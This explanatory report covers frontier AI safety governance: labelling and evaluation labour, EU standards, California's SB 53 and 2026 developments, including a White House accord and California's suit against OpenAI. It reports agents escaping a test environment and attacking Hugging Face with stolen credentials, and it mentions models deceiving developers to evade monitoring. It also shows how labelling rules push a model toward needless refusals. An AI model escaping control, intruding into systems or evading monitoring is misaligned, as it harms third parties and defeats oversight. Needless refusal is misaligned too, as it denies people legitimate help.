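# Who sets frontier AI safety standards, and who does the evaluation and labelling work

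## How safety rules, tests and labelled data are produced

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, called developers, train them; the best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three kinds of human work help to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. The first is writing safety standards, which are written rules, binding or voluntary, on how a developer must test, protect or report on a model. The second is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. The third is data labelling, also called annotation, in which people sort, describe, write, rank or score the examples used to train or test a model.

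Companies and public bodies in the United States, Europe and China set most frontier AI safety standards, while contractors in Africa, Asia and Latin America do much of the labelling. Evaluators include government scientists and specialists on short contracts, and nearly all of them depend on developers for access to the models they test.

### Four kinds of rule

Safety rules differ most in what happens to a company that ignores them.

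| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures and governments | Fines or orders, if a regulator enforces it |
| Harmonised standard (EU) | Technical experts, largely from industry, in European standards bodies | No penalty in itself, but the company loses a legal presumption in its favour |
| Voluntary code | Governments, industry groups or international bodies, often with the companies' help | Usually bad publicity; more if a regulator accepts the code as evidence of compliance |
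| Safety framework | The developer | Whatever the developer decides, unless a law holds it to its own document |

The industry experts who draft harmonised standards settle a good deal of what the EU's AI Act means in practice. Lawmakers deliberately kept the Act's requirements for high-risk systems abstract, and the experts turn them into voluntary standards that engineers can follow. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) traces this division of labour to the EU's general approach to product safety. Under Article 40, regulators presume that a company following a published standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. This applies to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. A company that doesn't use the standard has to show compliance by other means.

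The European Commission, the EU's executive, may write common specifications itself where no adequate standard exists, according to *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, the Portuguese government's guide to the AI Act. The Commission may also approve a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which gives the code some legal weight because companies can then use it to demonstrate compliance.

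Most AI policy instruments are not legally binding. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, catalogues 734 instruments from 2011 to 2024. Only 12 are laws and another 12 are binding agreements, while about 70 per cent are government programmes and recommendations.

A safety framework is the loosest of the four kinds, but it is often the most specific about frontier models. The developer names the risks it tests for, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on computer networks, and says what it will do at each level of risk. The people who write it know the model better than most regulators do, but they work for the company that wants to sell the model, and that company can rewrite the framework.

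### How labelled data trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent, but not helpful or careful. Much of its helpfulness and care comes from labellers, who contribute in two main ways.

Labellers write example requests and good answers to them. The developer's training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar answers more likely.

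They also rank. The model produces two answers to the same request and a labeller picks the better one. The developer collects many thousands of picks and uses them to train a separate "reward model", which gives any answer a score. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the labellers' choices. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score well.

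The reward model learns which responses count as better from the labellers' choices. If labellers are instructed to prefer a refusal whenever they feel unsure, the finished model will refuse more often, and the training calculations include no check that would identify this as a mistake.

Ranking is only one part of the work. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes a cycle in which workers collect and clean text, images and sound, annotate them, and then check the trained model's outputs for accuracy and safety. The cycle repeats because models are used in new situations and their performance drifts. Developers replace some of this labour with machine-made data, but the Aapti researchers argue that people still have to validate and correct that data.

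### How a test scores a model

An evaluation needs a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them, scoring criteria and usually a threshold for passing. Some scoring is mechanical, such as checking a multiple-choice answer against a key or testing whether code runs. Safety questions can rarely be scored this way. An answer might help someone build a weapon a little or a lot, so evaluators write a rubric (a list of what earns each score) for human experts or another model to apply.

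The number of tasks in a test limits what anyone can conclude from it. If an evaluator runs 300 prompts and sees no harmful answer, statisticians can estimate an upper limit on the true failure rate by dividing three by the number of prompts. This rule of thumb gives a limit of about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. It holds only if the prompts are a fair sample of what users will type, which they seldom are.

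Red teamers try to make a model or its safeguards fail, for example by presenting a request as fiction or spreading it over twenty harmless-looking messages. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a week without one is much weaker evidence that the model is secure, because an attacker with more time or skill might still get through.

Every test score depends on two kinds of power. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and what counts as harm. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, model access, data and money that the test needs. An evaluator with full design authority may still be unable to run its test, because the developer can switch off its access to the model.

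### One invented rule, from policy to release

This example is invented, numbers included.

A developer's safety team drafts a rule for its safety framework that the company will not release a model that gives meaningful help to anyone trying to poison a public water supply. The executives approve the rule before anyone has defined "meaningful", and nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

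A policy specialist at the developer then writes twelve pages of instructions for labellers, who should reject any answer that gives a dose, a point of entry or a way past the monitoring equipment, and accept general accounts of how water treatment works. The developer sends the instructions to a labelling firm, which recruits and manages labellers and sells their output. The firm's managers add a condition that any labeller who agrees with the firm's reviewers less than 98 per cent of the time loses the work.

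A labeller in another country gets a question from a user who claims to run a water treatment plant and asks how much chlorine is too much. Answer A gives the figure and answer B declines. The instructions don't mention plant operators. The labeller thinks A is better but picks B because she expects the reviewer to pick it. After several thousand picks like hers, the model is a little worse at helping the people who keep water safe, as a result of decisions made by the policy specialist and the firm's managers rather than by her.

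A third-party evaluator, an organisation separate from the developer, then has ten days under its contract to test a nearly finished version of the model. Its chemists write 400 prompts, grade every answer from 0 to 3 and count a 2 or a 3 as a failure. The developer has already set the maximum failure rate at 1 per cent. Six answers fail, or 1.5 per cent. The developer's staff read the six and argue that two contain only information found in textbooks. The evaluator regrades those two as passes, which leaves four failures, or exactly 1 per cent.

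The executives read a two-page summary, order a filter that blocks some questions about water systems, and release the model. The evaluator has no vote on these decisions. It may publish its report, but the developer has a contractual right to redact whatever it chooses first. No one tells the labeller about the decisions or the report.

A set of instructions, the habits of some reviewers and an argument over two answers mostly determined what "meaningful" meant in the framework. The framework's readers will never see any of these, though nobody broke a rule.

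GIZ reports that employers often require data labellers to be 98 to 99 per cent accurate, and that those who fall short risk dismissal or extra hours. Participants in its African consultation added that workers don't learn what the data is for or how it will be used.

### Two separate chains of contracts

Real labelling often involves more parties than the example does. A developer signs with a labelling firm, the firm may pass the job to a subcontractor or an online platform, and a worker then accepts a short contract or a single task. Instructions and money pass down this chain, and the finished data returns the same way.

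Data workers' legal position depends on how they are hired, and GIZ distinguishes several arrangements. Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Appen post tasks that scattered individuals complete as independent contractors, usually without a minimum wage or social security. Outsourcing firms such as Sama and CloudFactory put workers in offices, typically on short-term contracts, with supervisors and closer monitoring. Workers there can organise more easily because they meet one another. Some technology companies run their own task systems but recruit the workers through outside vendors. One newer hybrid is a pilot that Uber began in 12 Indian cities in September 2025, which let its drivers label data through the company's app.

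Participants in the African consultation said that layers of subcontracting left workers unable to tell who was responsible for wages, grievances or mental health care. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, argue that some companies use this ambiguity to avoid responsibility. Both accounts are difficult for outsiders to check because non-disclosure agreements forbid workers to discuss the job.

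The evaluators' chain is much shorter. Often it is a single agreement between the developer and either an evaluator or an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026), Britain set up the first publicly funded institute in November 2023, and several governments have since tested models jointly. An evaluation agreement can cover which version of the model the evaluator sees, for how long, who pays, what stays confidential and who may publish. Individual red teamers may sign directly with the developer.

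An evaluator normally has no contract with the labelling firm. It tests the model trained on the labelled data and isn't required to ask who did the labelling or on what terms, so a favourable evaluation is not evidence about the labellers' working conditions.

### What accountability requires

Because so many parties are involved, accountability needs a fairly strict definition. The political scientist Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to an explanation. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies nearly the same test to AI systems, requiring that people be able to request information from the system, discuss it and impose a sanction. For rules, tests and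 labelling, it is more useful to treat the company as the actor than the AI system.

Transparency and participation are often called accountability, but neither meets this definition. A developer that publishes a long safety report has given everybody information, but Bovens would not call the developer accountable unless some particular body can question the report and act on the answers. Consulting labellers before writing a rule is participation, which gives them a voice in advance, whereas accountability comes afterwards. Labellers could have a voice without accountability, or the reverse, and in the invented example they have neither.

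Evaluators are a harder case because they can ask questions and pass judgement but usually can't fine anyone or stop a release. Bovens counts damaging publicity as a consequence, and says consequences needn't come from the forum itself, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it. So a third-party evaluator can be part of real accountability if it is free to publish and if someone with power reads what it publishes. A broad redaction right limits what it can publish, and without an interested regulator, no one with power reads the findings.

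### Where the rules come from

The claim that a few places write the rules rests partly on a count of documents. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) reports on a review by the American think tank New America and the Igarapé Institute. Of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, two thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7 per cent from Latin America and Africa. The underlying brief for T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks that advises the G20, puts the total at over 470 and splits the 7 per cent into 5 for Latin America and the Caribbean and 2 for Africa.

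The review covers texts by governments, companies and civil society groups in more than 60 countries, but it counts a law and a page of company principles as one document each, so its totals are a poor guide to who holds power. In Igarapé's larger catalogue, China has 27 of the 734 instruments, fewer than Germany, yet its rules for generative AI are one of only three comprehensive AI laws listed as active by January 2025, alongside the EU's and Peru's. Counting documents also understates companies' influence. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that firms such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set de facto standards through the infrastructure and research they control, regardless of what written documents say.

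*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examines whether governments' AI frameworks are legally binding. Researchers in 135 countries checked government action on 17 policy topics between November 2023 and September 2025. The topics range from gender equality and children's rights to safety, redress and public procurement. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, it was binding in 58 per cent of cases in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) and 22 per cent in the Global South.

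Those percentages leave out topics on which a country has no framework, so they understate the gap. Northern countries cover 11.1 topics on average and Southern countries 4.7. Multiplying these averages by the percentages gives roughly six topics with binding frameworks per Northern country and one per Southern country.

Much of the Northern figure is EU law, though. Adams and colleagues counted the AI Act and two other EU regulations for each of the 21 EU members in the study, on ten topics. That could account for up to 210 binding cases, which would be most of the North's total based on the averages above. The method is reasonable, since the law does bind people in each of those countries, but it counts one legislature's output 21 times.

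The two studies also classify China differently. The New America and Igarapé review groups it with the United States and Europe as a leading rule-maker, while Adams and colleagues place it in the Global South. Neither study isolates rules for frontier models. The review includes general ethics guidelines, and the Index does not assess AI companies, so it does not cover safety frameworks. The two studies do support a broader and less surprising claim, that enforceable AI rules of any kind are scarce in most of the countries where labellers live. Worldwide, only 39 of the 135 countries have any framework on AI and labour protection.

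### How many people do the labelling

Nobody has a good count of data labellers. Du and Okolo write that the World Bank estimates there are between 150 and 430 million "data laborers", but the Bank was counting online gig workers, people who do paid tasks entirely online through a website or an app. Datta, Chen and colleagues (2023), summarising the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, put their number at 154 to 435 million. Fast Company lists software development and data entry among the jobs, alongside image tagging. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, likewise describes the figure as covering freelancing as well as micro-tasking, the small piecework jobs that include much labelling.

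The range is so wide because its two ends come from different methods and measure different things. For the lower figure, the World Bank team collected the number of registered users on gig platforms. Roughly 40 per cent of platforms don't publish this number, so the team predicted it from their web traffic. It then divided the total by 1.83 because workers tend to join more than one platform. The result was 154 million registered people, but many of them are inactive, and the count badly understates Chinese platforms.

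The higher figure comes from an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries, which received 7,015 complete responses, 956 of them from people who had done an online gig in the past year. The team scaled these up to whole regions using each country's share of traffic to gig platforms, then added 22 million for North America from older studies. Only 132.5 million of the total do gig work as a main activity. When the team checked its method against labour force data from Vietnam, the estimate for main gig workers was about 20 per cent too high, but the estimate for all gig workers was more than four times too high, so the higher figure is much less reliable than the lower one.

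Both figures are too broad to serve as counts of labellers, since they include many people who have never labelled anything. They also miss some people who label every day, because employees of outsourcing firms don't get their tasks through gig platforms and so may not appear in either figure.

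## American developers and the commitments they write for themselves

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of promises about how the companies will check their own frontier models. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that models under test had reached beyond their test environments, and some of those models had entered other organisations' computers.

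Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

### Four layers of checks

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints most of the wording. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises to do four things:

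1. Run internal controls that monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. Empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
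4. Designate an independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. But an outside accountant compares the books with accounting rules that the company did not write. The accord's auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the developer decides how they are intended to operate. If a developer set the threshold on its alarm for biological weapons so high that the alarm almost never went off, an auditor could still truthfully report that it works. The accord does not call for an opinion on the threshold, so the developer keeps authority over the design of its controls.

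The signatories also let each company choose its own auditor. The Indian newspaper Business Standard notes that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the published wording contains no promise to release them. Stan reports that the text set no penalties or timeline.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It is hard to see how they would, since the accord gives no company the right to read another's audit. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the board committee is a forum of sorts because it can question managers and demand changes, but it is also part of the company it oversees.

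### Who drafted the accord

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, appears to have been the main author of the pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch.

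The evidence for this comes from several anonymous sources. Stan counts three behind Gold's story and five behind a separate Politico report. Two of the five said that Huang and administration officials also helped to shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg publicly told reporters that the leaders had drafted the principles, which could still be true if one of them did most of the writing. By either account, the companies that the accord covers wrote much of it, within about ten days.

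### What the signatories have done since

The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The first firm dates came from a meeting on 3 December 2026, where representatives of all six companies met officials from Trump's AI task force. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) identifies the task force as the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

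CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House announced after the meeting. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

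These dates fill one of the gaps in the accord, though the White House set no penalty for missing them. Oddly, the auditors start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due. It is unclear whether the six companies will share one minimum standard or each write their own. The word "hire" means that the companies will pay the auditors. OpenAI had already linked its agreements with four outside assessors to the accord in November, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

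### Earlier promises

The accord came three years after developers began publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three rely on promises to add safeguards if test results are worrying.

Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon and Microsoft, as well as companies from China, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The White House accord contains no such promise, so in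 that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which five of the accord's six signatories (all but Nvidia) had already accepted.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments set their own thresholds and can change them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

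### What California's SB 53 requires

California has made some of these promises enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of how capable it is. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

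These large developers must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon and a model evading its developer's control.

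The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. Among them are

- how it defines the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them;
- what safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- how it protects unreleased models from theft;
- how it manages the risks of using models inside the company.

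SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to each subject but does not prescribe one. The law sets no threshold, specifies no test and requires no minimum amount of outside evaluation. In the invented example about a public water supply, a large developer would have to publish its rule against "meaningful help" and follow it, but could still decide what "meaningful" meant.

A large developer can change its framework without needing anyone's approval. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though it may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

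The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the law also protects whistleblowers. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but it may also encourage them to make vaguer ones, since it is easier to catch a company breaking a commitment to a precise test. Anthropic was more hopeful when it endorsed the bill in September 2025, arguing that without a law, competition would tempt developers to cut back the safety and disclosure work they were already doing.

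Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Under the narrow definition of an incident, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if its conduct shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

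### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under much older and more general law than SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta filed two claims in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that it created a public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

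The case centres on an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the complaint, about 700 agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days. OpenAI had itself disclosed the attack and said that its AI got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as summarised in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

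California and OpenAI agree that the attack happened but disagree about who is to blame. California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about how safely it tests its models.

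Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases where OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling investigators. The complaint dismisses the company's answers to the state's subpoenas as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

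OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests models, and to make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would grow if the court counted every misleading statement or every misled customer, but the court order is probably the larger threat.

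A company that falsely tells the public it follows a safety practice may have broken consumer protection law, even if no statute required the practice. A signatory of the White House accord that never hired the auditor it promised might therefore face a deception claim, though no court has tested this idea.

### What the federal testing institute can require

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It can write voluntary guidelines, test models and publish its findings, but it cannot demand access to an unreleased model, delay a release or fine anyone.

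CAISI therefore relies on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to new models before and after release, and the newsletter Superintelligence reports later agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download, and it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. It depends most on developers' goodwill for unreleased American models, which are the ones the US government most wants to understand.

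An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for the government to vet the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Less than two weeks before the signing, Trump had postponed a similar order because he was concerned that it could weaken America's technological lead.

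Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, Semafor reported, but the White House would not say whether it planned to publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to release it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers test for or what would count as a bad result.

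### The Paris Call

France led a parallel effort. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the White House accord. The US and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call.

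The two agreements differ more in their obligations than in their signatories. Signatories of the Paris Call promise outside testing "where appropriate", which is looser than the accord's unqualified promise to work with an external auditor. But they also agree to share alerts about serious incidents, and the accord has no equivalent. An alert about escaped agents could help other companies secure their test environments, whereas a report to OpenAI's board would help only OpenAI. The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

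### The argument over developer-written rules

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argued for starting with voluntary rules in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his view, companies can adopt and revise such rules while the science of testing is still young, and regulators can later enforce the ones that work. Zuckerberg defended the accord more modestly, calling it a start and something "the whole industry could come to". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, went further, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

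Developers also see problems before anyone else can. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment. A government review limited to the last month before release could easily miss an accident like that, because the danger arises while the developer is still testing.

Critics draw the opposite lesson from the same attack. Bonta blames "an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people inside the company knew about the risks, but their warnings did not change the decision. The internal team in the accord's second layer could also be ignored, unless the board committee is willing to overrule the executives.

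Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023 and voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* (2024), an article for The Economist, they concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. OpenAI's board had unusually strong powers on paper, so their experience is a reason to doubt the accord's fourth layer, though it comes from one company and they were parties to the dispute.

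Voluntary disclosure has also been slow. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often revealed escapes by their agents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Developers' technical knowledge is a good reason to have them help write the tests. It is a much weaker reason to let them choose the auditor, set the pass mark and decide whether to release the results, since an outside body could do all three with their advice. Some of the signatories seem to accept part of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security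 audits.

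## European standards and the code for general-purpose models

Unlike the White House accord, the EU's AI Act is a law that regulators enforce, but it leaves much of its detail to two groups of drafters, who worked separately and under different rules. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes harmonised standards, so far mainly for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. A team of independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter covers frontier models.

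When a company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, the tool has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, and the model's developer has separate duties under the Act. JTC 21's work doesn't help the developer much yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, standards for general-purpose models will arrive in August 2027 or later, and developers can rely on the code until then.

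### How JTC 21 makes a standard

The Commission starts the process with a formal request. It first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and issued a revised request in 2025.

Experts then draft the text in working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* describes how they join through a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, and pay a membership fee. In a working group they speak for themselves or their employers and try to reach consensus, but only the national bodies vote. Each body runs a "mirror committee" that agrees on a national position, and the head of its delegation has to present that position to JTC 21 even if he or she disagrees with it.

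CEN and CENELEC open a completed draft to comments in a public enquiry, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the approved text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption of compliance begins only with that publication. Governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

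So far only one standard, EN 18286, has been both published and referenced in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the Official Journal reference to 14 October 2026. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. It would still have to show separately that people can oversee its system properly, because a different article requires that.

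Four organisations represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. They can argue in working groups but cannot vote. The Commission gives them about €4.2 million a year in total for their work on all standards, not just those for AI.

Engineers have long used harmonised standards for questions such as whether a toy will catch fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, where the questions are less technical. It requires the risk that remains after a company takes precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much bias in a hiring tool would be acceptable. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that harm might remain even after a company completes every step a standard prescribes.

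### The Corporate Europe Observatory count

The public can't look up who the committee's experts work for. CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify the members of JTC21. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations on "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts clearly described as members, and found a few more in speaker profiles for talks and conferences. The final list had 143 names.

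| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together make up 55 per cent. Nearly a quarter of the corporate experts worked for American firms, including four people at Microsoft and four at IBM.

The researchers could not confirm every name, and they missed some. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. Assuming exactly 200 experts and no errors among the 143 names, the share from companies and consultancies would be between 39 per cent, if none of the missing 57 came from industry, and 68 per cent, if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias, but consultants looking for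 clients are probably more likely than civil servants to mention committee work on LinkedIn.

The Commission's statements differ on whether industry held a majority. In the same response, it acknowledged that industry did. In 2026 it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission gave no response rate. Some of the difference may come from the category "independents", since a self-employed consultant with corporate clients could plausibly choose that label.

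### Who has influence on the committee

Even an accurate headcount of experts would be a weak measure of influence, because experts don't vote and few of them write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. Another expert had watched people from seven countries make very similar points before realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations.

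These accounts come from interviews, several of them anonymous. They are good evidence of how a large company could steer the committee, but weaker evidence of how often this has happened. The make-up of the national committees is probably more informative than the 143 names, because each country decides how to vote in its national committee. Industry holds more than half the seats on France's committee, and civil society holds about 4 per cent. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part despite Brexit, 2 of the 89 committee members come from civil society.

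The big companies lost the clearest dispute on record. According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, American technology firms pushed hard for JTC 21 to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. That standard is concerned with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profit. The Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, in a working group that the small-business organisation convenes. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, during which smaller companies had no standard to follow.

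### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Commission had denied responsibility for how the standards bodies work. That was hard to reconcile with two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The court held in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the bodies' work in detail, and in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

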